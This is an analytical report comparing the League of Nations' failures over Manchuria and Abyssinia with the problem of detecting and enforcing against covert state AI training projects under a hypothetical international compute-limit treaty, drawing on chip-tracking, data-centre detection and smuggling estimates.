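# 1930s territorial aggression and covert frontier AI development: how the two enforcement problems differ

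## What did the League have to enforce, and what would an AI agreement have to enforce?

The League of Nations, founded in January 1920 after the First World War, was the first large-scale attempt in modern times to keep the peace through a standing association of states. Its members promised to respect one another's territory and to act together against any member that went to war in breach of the League's rules. Two great powers broke that promise in the 1930s, and the League failed to stop them. Japan seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931 and 1932, and Italy conquered Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in 1935 and 1936.

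Members of the League had to stop an army that had crossed a frontier, whereas parties to an agreement limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have to stop a computation, most likely inside a guarded building on the offender's own soil. The League's two failures are an obvious warning about the difficulty of holding a great power to such an agreement, but the warning may not apply because of this difference.

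### What League members had promised

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, had 26 articles, which the State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* reproduces with annotations. Four of them mattered most in the crises of the 1930s. Under Article 10, members undertook to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and political independence. Article 11 made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League and let any member call for an immediate meeting of the Council, the smaller body in which the great powers had permanent seats. Article 15 required members to bring dangerous disputes to the Council if they did not send them to arbitration or a court. The Council then tried to settle the dispute and, if it failed, published a report with recommendations. Article 16 treated a member that went to war in disregard of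 these procedures as having committed an act of war against all the others. They undertook to cut off trade and finance with it at once, and the Council had to recommend what armed forces each should contribute.

The penalty in Article 16 applied to a "resort to war" in breach of Articles 12, 13 or 15, not directly to a breach of the promise in Article 10. Those three articles required states to take a dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and then wait three months after the result before going to war. A state that did this could, in some cases, fight lawfully. Lawyers in 1931 also still treated war as a formal legal condition that began with a declaration, so a government that sent in its army without one could argue that Article 16 did not apply.

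Voting was a further obstacle. Article 5 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* required every member at the meeting, including the accused, to agree to most decisions of substance. Under Article 15, however, the votes of the parties to the dispute did not count towards the report. The League also had no troops. According to the international lawyer White in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security*, the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, wanted an international army, but the British and Americans refused. Economic sanctions depended on each member doing its duty. Tsagourias and White, in *Collective Security*, class the League as a system of decentralised decisions and action. In practice, some fifty governments each had to decide to hurt their own trade.

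### Manchuria and Abyssinia in outline

On 18 September 1931 a bomb went off beside a Japanese-owned railway near the Manchurian city of Mukden. The Japanese army blamed Chinese nationalists and invaded Manchuria. By the end of February 1932 it had broken organised Chinese resistance, and Japan then presented the territory as a new state, Manchukuo, which the Japanese army controlled. According to the State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, the worldwide depression left little support for sanctions, and the United States, which had never joined the League, confined itself to refusing recognition. After a League commission of inquiry reported in October 1932, the Assembly found against Japan on 24 February 1933, with only Japan opposed, and set up a committee to maintain the refusal to recognise Manchukuo. Japan gave notice on 27 March 1933 that it would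 leave the League. Members never imposed sanctions over Manchuria under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, and Japan held the territory until 1945.

The Abyssinian crisis began with a border clash at the oasis of Walwal on 5 December 1934. Abyssinia, a League member since 1923, appealed to the League on 3 January 1935. Months of diplomacy followed. *Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, records that the Council appointed one committee on 6 September to seek a peaceful settlement and another on 26 September, made up of every Council member except the two parties, to draw up the report that Article 15 required. Italy invaded on 3 October. Four days later the members of the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant.

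The League then imposed sanctions, which EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* dates to 11 October, though the main package took effect only on 18 November. They covered loans and a range of imports and exports but left out oil, iron and coal. The war ended on 5 May 1936 with Abyssinia under Italian occupation, and League members lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

### What a training run needs, and what it leaves behind

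Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers produce such a system in a training run, a computation that lasts days to months. The run adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until the model does well on very large amounts of data. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand. These models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

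The inputs are bulky and expensive. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard model, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand at that price would cost more than $300 million. The chips also need a data centre, and the largest ones draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site at 12 months and the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre at around four months. Skilled researchers are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can push this research forward.

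A trained model is harder to control than the chips used to make it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Foreign consuls in the region could have watched Japan withdraw its army from Manchuria, but a government that promised to delete a forbidden model could not easily prove that no copy remained. Scher and colleagues conclude that states have to stop a dangerous system before anyone has trained it, because afterwards they would also need to police the everyday running of models, with much more intrusive controls.

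### The reference agreement

No treaty of this kind exists, so a comparison with the Covenant needs a hypothetical one. The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it, and they want a halt that might last decades. Readers who don't share that view can still use their design, because most of its mechanisms would work for any limit on large-scale training.

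Under one proposed agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join for the benefits or under pressure. The parties ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation (10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, in the draft), and they approve and monitor runs somewhat below that size. They track new chips as they leave the factory and search for existing ones using intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. They also limit research, because a cap on computation alone would allow increasingly capable systems. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year.

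*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts similar ideas into treaty language. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a facility that its government has declared to a new international agency. (Sixteen H100s at full theoretical speed would need about two years to reach the cap.) Governments get 120 days to find and gather up their chips, and inspectors must be able to visit the sites. The agency can also inspect a suspect site at short notice if a majority of its 15-member Executive Council votes to do so. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have seats but no veto, so action is easier to approve than it was under the League's rule. Washington and Beijing might not sign a treaty on these terms,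 though. Scher and colleagues instead start with a council on which those two are the only initial members, so neither can outvote the other.

In this report, "the reference agreement" means a treaty of this general kind: the United States and China lead it, and it caps the size of training runs and requires parties to declare large computing sites and open them to inspection. A covert project is AI development that a party hides because the agreement forbids it. Article 8 of the League Covenant was a weak precedent for these rules. It required members to exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments and, once they had adopted limits, not to exceed them without the Council's consent. But neither Article 8 nor the advisory commission under Article 9 gave anyone a right to inspect.

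No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt, and Finke still discusses limits on training as proposals. This section therefore compares what governments did under the League with forecasts of how the reference agreement would work.

The plan for dealing with violators is also the least developed part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations would not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on diplomacy and sanctions, with other ways of disrupting a project as a backup. Finke, who assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, expects that the great powers would face only minor material pressure and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

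### What collective security requires

The League's scheme is called collective security, an arrangement in which all members undertake to act against any member that breaks the peace. The phrase does not appear in the Covenant, but White notes that by 1935 it had come to describe the League's response to Italy. Collective security differs from an alliance, in which some states band together against a known outsider, because the offender may be any member, including a friend.

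The American political scientist Inis Claude wrote a standard account of what a collective security system needs. *Claude*, peixian's reading notes on his chapter, lists the requirements. Some concern belief. Governments and peoples must accept that aggression far away endangers them too, trust the system to work, and be ready to use it against any aggressor on behalf of any victim. Others concern the distribution of power. There should be several great powers of about equal strength, so that no offender outweighs the rest. Membership should be universal, arms levels low, and economies interdependent enough for a boycott to hurt. Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1948 that the states supplying the force must also agree on the order they are defending and put it ahead of their own quarrels. A. F. K. Organski's 1960 list begins with the requirement that members be able to agree on which state is the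 aggressor.

That condition is hard to meet. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* points out that a United Nations committee took 24 years to agree on a definition of aggression, and that the one it produced in 1974 had too many exceptions to be much help. Its more awkward objection is that collective security works when most powers already agree about justice and aggression, which is when they need it least.

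The League of the 1930s met few of these conditions. The United States stayed out, and the Soviet Union joined only in September 1934, eleven months after Germany gave notice of withdrawal. The reference agreement could be made only if the American and Chinese governments had both become afraid of unrestricted AI, so it would begin with some of the shared conviction that Morgenthau asked for, though Finke warns that governments may revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. But the agreement would lack the several equal powers that Claude describes. AI has two leaders, with American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on Finke's figures. If one of the two cheats, the only state of comparable weight left to organise a response is its chief rival, whose accusations other governments will have reason to discount.

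### From breach to remedy

Enforcing any such rule takes five steps, which this report calls the enforcement chain. Someone has to notice the breach and attribute it, which means establishing who is responsible. The members then have to judge the breach unlawful, agree to act, and act in time to matter.

League members completed the early steps of enforcement but failed at the later ones. The world knew within days that Japanese troops were taking Manchurian cities, but the Assembly took 17 months to pass judgment, and its members then agreed on nothing stronger than non-recognition. Over Abyssinia, members passed judgment in four days and agreed on the first sanctions about four days later. The last step failed because the sanctions left out the goods that Italy's army most needed, and the war was over in seven months.

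If the early steps become doubtful as well, the odds of success fall quickly. As an illustration, if each of the five steps independently had a four-in-five chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in three. In reality the steps are not independent, and this probably lowers the odds further, because a government that would rather not act can use any doubt about the facts as an excuse.

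People who think an AI agreement would be harder to enforce than the Covenant can point to four possible differences. Each needs testing, and there is already some reason to doubt it.

One difference is that a state cannot conquer a province unnoticed, but it might be able to hide a data centre, in which case enforcement would fail at the first step, detection. Hiding one is harder because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and the power to run them, and the chip supply chain depends on few suppliers. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood the stakes.

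Dual use would make violations of an AI agreement hard to judge, because the same chips can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. A hall full of AI chips has many more innocent explanations, such as medical research, than a tank column on the wrong side of a border. *If Anyone Builds It* treats any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then not have to establish intent, but a party could commit the treaty's gravest offence while doing something useful.

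A breach of an AI agreement would also lack an immediate victim. Abyssinia went to the League nine months before the invasion because it could see that Italy wanted its land. A training run takes nobody's land and happens within a state's own borders. Article 15 barred the Council from making recommendations on matters that international law left solely to a state's domestic jurisdiction, and without a treaty, the size of a training run is still very largely such a matter. Scher and colleagues would answer that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so every state is a potential victim and has grounds to complain. It is much less certain that governments would feel that way about a machine that had not yet harmed anybody.

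The last claim is that many people would welcome what the agreement forbids. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, and that companies with money at stake would work to get the limit relaxed. Conquest also had supporters. Much of the Japanese public saw Manchuria as an economic lifeline in the depression, and newspapers that opposed the war lost sales. But few people outside Japan expected to gain from the conquest, whereas a new drug from a forbidden model might find buyers in the countries that were supposed to punish its makers.

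## How clear were the facts in Manchuria and Abyssinia?

The facts were mostly clear to League members in Abyssinia, which supports contrasting the open conquests of the 1930s with a hidden AI project. They were less clear in Manchuria. Members could see the occupation, but they did not know who had started the fighting, disagreed about whether the Japanese troops had a right to be in the region, and could not tell whether Tokyo was giving the orders.

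### The explosion near Mukden

Colonel Seishirō Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in southern Manchuria, planned the incident as a pretext for taking the whole region. Their plan was ready by the end of May 1931, and they brought it forward when the war minister in Tokyo sent a general to restrain the army. At about 10.20 on the night of 18 September, a lieutenant set off a small charge beside the South Manchuria Railway, some 800 metres from a Chinese barracks. It damaged about a metre and a half of one rail. A train from Changchun passed over the spot and reached Mukden at 10.30. Japanese troops then attacked the barracks, and by the next evening they held the city.

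The Japanese version of events came out first. On 19 September Andrew Lynch, the American vice consul in Mukden, reported by telegram that, according to the Japanese consulate, 400 Chinese soldiers had cut the railway line about 20 miles north of the city and 150 Japanese were fighting them. The U.S. State Department later published the telegram. The next day Lynch doubted that the explosion had caused the occupation, or that Japanese consular officials believed it had, according to the summary of his dispatch in the department's *List of Papers*.

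Washington was slower to commit itself. On 19 September the Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told reporters that Mukden was apparently a clash between subordinates, so the treaties against war did not apply. Three days later his department told the League's secretary-general that it did not have enough facts, but that the Japanese movement looked aggressive and carefully prepared. That same day, four days after the Mukden incident, the American minister in China, Nelson Johnson, correctly reported by telegram that the occupation was "an aggressive act by Japan apparently long planned". He added that he had found no evidence of an accident or of minor officials acting on their own.

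Newspaper readers had much less to go on. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Manchurian Crisis* (1931), published that November, still described "alleged" Chinese efforts to blow up a railway bridge, though there was no bridge at the site. The Japanese army also controlled how news left Mukden. In *The Consul General at Mukden (Myers) to the Secretary of State*, Myers (1931) reported on 3 October that the Japanese were holding the radio station and that their telegraph was the only way to send a message out. In 1948, the war crimes tribunal in Tokyo found that Japanese officers had planned the incident, but the catalogue entry for the Library of Congress' *Situation in Manchuria* still blames the explosion on "anti-Japanese activists".

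### Soldiers who were already there

Japan already had an army in Manchuria, so it did not need to send one across a frontier. After defeating Russia in 1905, it had taken over the Russian lease on the Kwantung peninsula and the railway running north from it. The peace treaty allowed 15 guards per kilometre of line, so Japan claimed the right to keep up to 15,000 soldiers there. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japanese strength rose from 12,000 to 14,400 after the Mukden clash, which was still within the limit. China had not been a party to the treaty, and on 25 September 1931 its foreign ministry denied that any treaty let Japan keep troops on the railway and put their number at more than 50,000.

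Japan broke its promises when its soldiers left the railway zone, seized cities and installed new local governments, so a count of soldiers would not have revealed the breach. Inspectors under the reference agreement could face the same difficulty at a declared data centre, where the chips may be lawful and only the computation running on them forbidden.

Japan claimed self-defence, and the claim had some basis. About 230,000 Japanese lived in Manchuria, along with 800,000 Koreans who held Japanese nationality, according to *After the Enquiry*, an online essay on the League's investigation. Chinese boycotts and disputes over railways and land had made relations very tense. But self-defence was also an excuse Japan could stretch. When its delegate accepted a Council resolution against further fighting on 10 December 1931, he reserved the right to act against "bandits and lawless elements".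 Eleven days later the army began what it called large-scale anti-bandit operations, and on 3 January 1932 it took Chinchow, a Chinese-held city in south-west Manchuria. The League's investigators later observed that the Japanese called everyone who fought them a bandit, including regular Chinese troops.

### Who was giving the orders?

Japan's delegate told the Council on 28 September 1931 that there never had been, and never would be, any question of a military occupation of Manchuria. Ten days later Japanese aircraft bombed Chinchow, and in November the army captured Tsitsihar, far north of the railway zone.

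He may not have been lying. The cabinet in Tokyo had met on 19 September and ordered the army to stop. Stimson wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador* (1931) that the news seemed to have reached Tokyo only after most of the acts had taken place. Myrup (2026), in *Peace or sovereignty*, describes a false-flag operation carried out without official orders from the capital. Historians still disagree about how much the lack of orders matters. Sadako Ogata treated the invasion as the Kwantung Army's own initiative, in defiance of the government, while James Crowley stressed that the officers and the civilian leaders had much the same aims.

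The doubt gave other governments a reason to wait. China asked for a neutral commission of inquiry in September, but Stimson opposed it on 23 September because he feared that outside investigators would inflame Japanese nationalism and rally it behind the army. He hoped to give the civilians in Tokyo a chance to regain control, but they did not, and their cabinet fell in December.

Attribution was thus harder than it looks in hindsight. Everyone knew that Japanese soldiers were in Mukden, but it was much less clear whether the Japanese state had decided to put them there. A foreign minister who cannot control the army gives the same false assurances as one who is lying. A security service or company running a covert AI project might put its head of government in the same position. That leader would then sincerely deny the project, and outsiders would have even less evidence to check the denial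 against than Stimson did.

### The Lytton Commission

In October the Council tried to set a date for Japan's withdrawal, but Japan's vote alone blocked the attempt. On 21 November, two days after taking Tsitsihar, Japan itself proposed a commission of inquiry. It apparently hoped that investigators who saw conditions in China would accept its view.

The commission's report opens with its mandate, which is reprinted in *李顿调查团档案文献集*, a Chinese collection of the commission's papers. The Council's resolution of 10 December appointed five people "to study on the spot and to report to the Council" on anything that threatened peace between China and Japan. They could choose which questions to examine, but they had no power "to interfere with the military arrangements of either Party". Their chairman, the Earl of Lytton, found these terms "rather ironical". Lytton (1932) pointed out in *Manchuria*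 that the terms referred to circumstances that might disturb the peace, but the whole of Manchuria was under Japanese occupation by the time he and his colleagues reached Tokyo.

Lytton, who had briefly been acting viceroy of India, served on the commission with an American general, a French general, an Italian diplomat and the last governor of German East Africa. The European members sailed on 3 February 1932, the week Japanese troops entered Harbin, the last big city in Manchuria outside their control. The commissioners travelled via New York, spent eight days in Tokyo, and continued through Shanghai, Nanking and Peking before reaching Manchuria around 20 April.

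The commissioners stayed in Manchuria for about six weeks, and the occupying army had a good deal of influence over what they saw. The Manchukuo authorities at first objected to the entry of the commission's Chinese adviser. Japanese officers said they could not guarantee safety on the railway to Tsitsihar, so only some of the staff went there, by air. The Japanese or Manchukuo authorities introduced most of the local delegations that the commissioners met. The commissioners partly got round this by arranging private interviews, and they also received many written complaints.

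The Lytton Commission finished its report on 4 September 1932. It found that an explosion had undoubtedly occurred on or near the railway, but that the southbound train had arrived on time and any damage was "not in itself sufficient to justify military action". The Japanese operations that night "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence", it concluded, though it did not rule out that officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves. It also found that Manchukuo could not have come into being without Japanese troops and officials, so it was not the product of a genuine independence movement.

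The commissioners gave the Japanese and Chinese accounts of the night without saying who had set the charge. Ignorance does not seem to have been the main reason. According to an American diplomatic report from Tokyo that July, none of the five doubted Japan's guilt. But the French member, General Henri Claudel, would not let Japan be portrayed as the aggressor, and a unanimous report mattered a great deal to the League. When newspapers announced that the commission had found Japan guilty, Lytton replied that its members "were neither judge nor jury" and compared them to a witness.

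The commissioners also warned that the issues were "not as simple" as people made out (quoted in *Manchurian Dispute*, a report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, December 1932). Manchuria was legally part of China, yet its rulers had negotiated independently with foreign powers, and Japan had its own soldiers, courts and police there. The Assembly later agreed in its own report that this was not "a simple case of the violation of the frontier of one country".

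A government looking for reasons to hold back could find them in passages like these. But I don't read them as a finding that the case was evenly balanced, and neither did the Assembly. Its report added that Japanese troops had indisputably seized a large part of China by force, and that "no question of Chinese responsibility can arise" for events after 18 September 1931.

Japan disputed the commission's evidence in a formal reply, *Observations of the Japanese Government on the Report of the Commission* (League of Nations, 1932). Smaller members such as Sweden, Ireland and Czechoslovakia wanted a quick decision against Japan, while Britain and France kept trying to coax it into concessions. The Assembly adopted its report on 24 February 1933, with Japan voting against and Siam abstaining.

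### Walwal and the invasion of Abyssinia

The facts of the clash that began the Abyssinian crisis were, if anything, less clear than those of the Mukden incident, because there may have been no plot to uncover. In November 1934 British and Abyssinian surveyors, escorted by several hundred Abyssinian soldiers, reached the wells at Walwal and found Somali troops there under Italian command. Italy had held the wells for several years, and although most maps put them far inside Abyssinia, nobody had marked the frontier on the ground. The British surveyors withdrew to avoid trouble, but the two forces stayed facing each other until they fought on 5 December. More than a hundred Abyssinians and perhaps thirty to fifty men on the Italian side died, and each government accused the other's soldiers of firing first.

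Abyssinia asked for arbitration under its 1928 treaty of friendship with Italy. Italy instead demanded an apology and compensation. It accepted arbitration only after Abyssinia had gone to the League, and months of argument followed over what the arbitrators could consider. Abyssinia wanted them to decide whose territory Walwal was, since that would show whether the Italian garrison had a right to be there. Italy refused, and in August 1935 the Council agreed that they would not consider who owned Walwal. On 3 September the arbitrators unanimously held neither government responsible for the fighting.

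Italy invaded thirty days later, on 3 October. Its troops crossed the Mareb river from Eritrea at dawn, and its aircraft bombed the town of Adowa. Troopships had been passing through the Suez Canal for months, in full view of the British, and Mussolini had addressed the nation about the coming war the evening before. It was therefore clear, without a commission of inquiry, who had crossed the frontier and on whose orders.

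Italy still claimed self-defence, arguing that Abyssinia was mobilising against Italian colonies. A committee of six Council members rejected this argument in two days. They reasoned that a state's security measures on its own soil do not free its neighbour from its obligations under the Covenant. They also held that Article 16 could apply without a declaration of war, which closed the loophole that had helped Japan. On 7 October every Council member except Italy accepted the committee's conclusion that Italy had gone to war in breach of Article 12.

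### Four days and 525 days

The League Assembly voted 525 days after the Mukden explosion, while the Council reached its finding four days after the invasion of Abyssinia. These figures exaggerate how much faster the League worked in 1935, because its members had already been dealing with the Abyssinian dispute for nine months when the invasion began. Counting both cases from the first clash makes the gap much smaller.

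| Days after the first clash | Manchuria | Abyssinia |
|---|---|---|
| Victim appeals to the League | 3 | 29 |
| Investigators or arbitrators finish their work | 352 | 272 |
| League body finds against the attacker | 525 | 306 |

Fact-finding accounts for little of the delay over Manchuria. The Council took 83 days to decide on an inquiry. The commissioners signed their report 269 days later, having spent only about 45 of those days in Manchuria. For the last 173 days, a third of the total, the report was complete and members were trying to negotiate a settlement.

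Procedure made a large difference. China first appealed under Article 11, which gave Japan a veto, and did not invoke Article 15 until 29 January 1932. By October 1935 the Council was already handling the Abyssinian dispute under Article 15, so Italy's vote did not count and a committee was working on the report. Governments were also more willing to judge Italy, partly because they had watched the League fail in Manchuria.

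Italy's openness helped because hesitant governments could not use doubt about the facts as an excuse. A Japanese-style campaign of local incidents and promised withdrawals would probably have delayed the Council by at least some weeks. But the League never established who fired first at Walwal, and the Assembly condemned Japan's operations without establishing who had set the charge at Mukden. The League did not need either answer, because Article 12 ruled out fighting before a peaceful procedure had run its course, whoever had started the trouble. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has the same advantage, since its ban applies whatever the developer's purpose.

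Even after 525 days, the Assembly did not declare that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant, the finding required for sanctions under Article 16. On 11 March 1932, before Lytton reached Manchuria, members had adopted a policy of refusing to recognise Japan's gains, and after reading his report they did little more than repeat it. Better evidence in the first week would probably not have produced sanctions. Over Abyssinia, members had the evidence and made the formal finding of a breach at once, but they still chose sanctions too weak to stop the war.

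Slow fact-finding would do more damage under the reference agreement, because a training run can be over in months. The Lytton Commission took 132 days to reach Manchuria after the Council's resolution, slightly longer than the fastest data-centre build in Finke's figures. When fighting broke out in Shanghai in late January 1932, the League turned to foreign consuls already living in the city, and their first report was ready in about ten days. Resident inspectors at declared computing sites could work at roughly the consuls' pace if the forbidden training run was at a site they knew about.

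## How well could a state hide a forbidden AI project?

A great power could probably hide a small AI project for years, but it would struggle to hide one that rivalled the leading laboratories. Resident inspectors at declared sites would help little in either case, because a covert project would use chips that its government had never declared. Other governments would have to find the building, the chips, the money or the people. Their chances depend mainly on how much computing the forbidden work needs, and better algorithms reduce that amount every year.

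### What would give a project away

Chip sales are the best place to start looking for a hidden project, because so few companies can make the chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do.

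*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many AI chips can be traced to their owners. (A GPU is the type of processor most used for AI.) Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in Chinese hands without a named owner, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace most of the untraced chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling holds only if the known owners still have their chips and can show them to an inspector. Epoch had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

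Larger data centres are easier to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) draws about 10 megawatts day and night and must shed all of it as heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers they need normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, which found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their case for detection at 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

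In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the agencies "develop and operationalize" their own means of monitoring computing power, which suggests that they were not yet using such means regularly. Electricity records would help, because data centers use about as much power at night as at noon and few other customers do. But only the utility has those records, and in a covert project the utility would answer to the government that was cheating. Cryptocurrency mines also use power at a steady rate, so they could be mistaken for data centers. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

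Spending is weaker evidence of a hidden project. At 2025 prices, half a million H100s would cost nearly $16 billion. A company could not easily keep that out of its accounts, but a great power might be able to spread it over a few years of its secret budget. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest auditing an organisation's cash flows for inconsistencies. They consider this a supplementary method because a state can forge the documents, although forgery is riskier when the forgers might talk.

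Anyone involved in the project could expose it. Baker and his co-authors counted the contributors listed in the papers on several well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists leave out most of the people who built the data centres or supplied the parts. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. Nobody knows the true rate, and a state would choose loyal staff and monitor them.

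Inspectors could improve the odds of detection by meeting employees regularly and in private. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret state project would need protection more than money, so the paper proposes asylum for the whistleblower's family as well.

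The number of people who could reveal a covert project is likely to shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. A covert project would still need builders, technicians and somebody in charge, but far fewer researchers. That would leave intelligence agencies with fewer potential informants, yet *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that human sources will become more important because AI will flood agencies with noise and disinformation.

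### Smaller sites and scattered ones

The physical signs fade quickly as a site shrinks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100e looks like that of a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. Smaller sites are also harder to find because there are many more innocent buildings to rule out. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

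Whether small sites matter depends on the agreement's cap. The numbers below assume a run of about four months on H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, its full theoretical speed. All three caps come from published proposals.

| Cap on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in four months | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 H100e | Nothing distinctive |
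| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 H100e | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 H100e | About 100 megawatts of power use and a large cooling plant |

Real training runs are slower than this, so a violator would need perhaps two or three times as many chips. Even so, satellites could help to police the loosest cap but would be nearly useless for the strictest, the one in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Enforcing that cap would depend on the accompanying controls on small clusters and on the chip records. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would fall far short of today's frontier, so for now the breaches that are easiest to hide are the less dangerous ones.

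A state could also divide a large training run among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to become practical at an extra cost that a determined government would accept. Google already trained its early Gemini models across more than one data centre. Smaller sites are harder to detect by their power demand, cooling and construction. But dividing the work does not reduce the number of chips, and more sites need more builders and technicians. For this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

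Scattering a project also gives investigators more chances to find part of it. If each of twenty sites had an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, the chance that all twenty stayed hidden would be 12%. If the chance per site were one in fifty, the whole project would stay hidden about two times in three. After finding one site, investigators could question its employees and trace its deliveries to look for the others.

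At present, a state can scatter a training run only so far. The largest successful run on widely separated machines had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. An estimate quoted there is that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world, and no government could use that many without anyone noticing.

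Research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so he thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need a lot of chips.

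### What chip smuggling shows

Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how well AI hardware can be moved covertly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China in breach of those controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

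Epoch estimated the amount of computing power smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of this. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed reportedly had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch then discounted for allegations that might prove false and assumed that outsiders had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. The figure of a quarter draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

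These medians are close, but both depend on guesses about what went undetected. Epoch says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between detection rates of 10% and 80%.

Export controls and sales records failed to keep track of several hundred thousand smuggled chips, many of which are presumably still running in China. If China joined the reference agreement, its first declaration would have to include these chips, but other governments could not list them in advance and would not know how many to expect.

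Chip smuggling into China shows that buyers can evade American export controls, but it shows much less about whether a state could hide a working AI project from a treaty's inspectors. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, and in 2024 reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering them. The buyers had to deceive American suppliers and officials, but once the chips had arrived they had little reason to hide them from their own government. The United States also had no right to send inspectors after a missing shipment. The reference agreement would give it that right and require the Chinese government to help.

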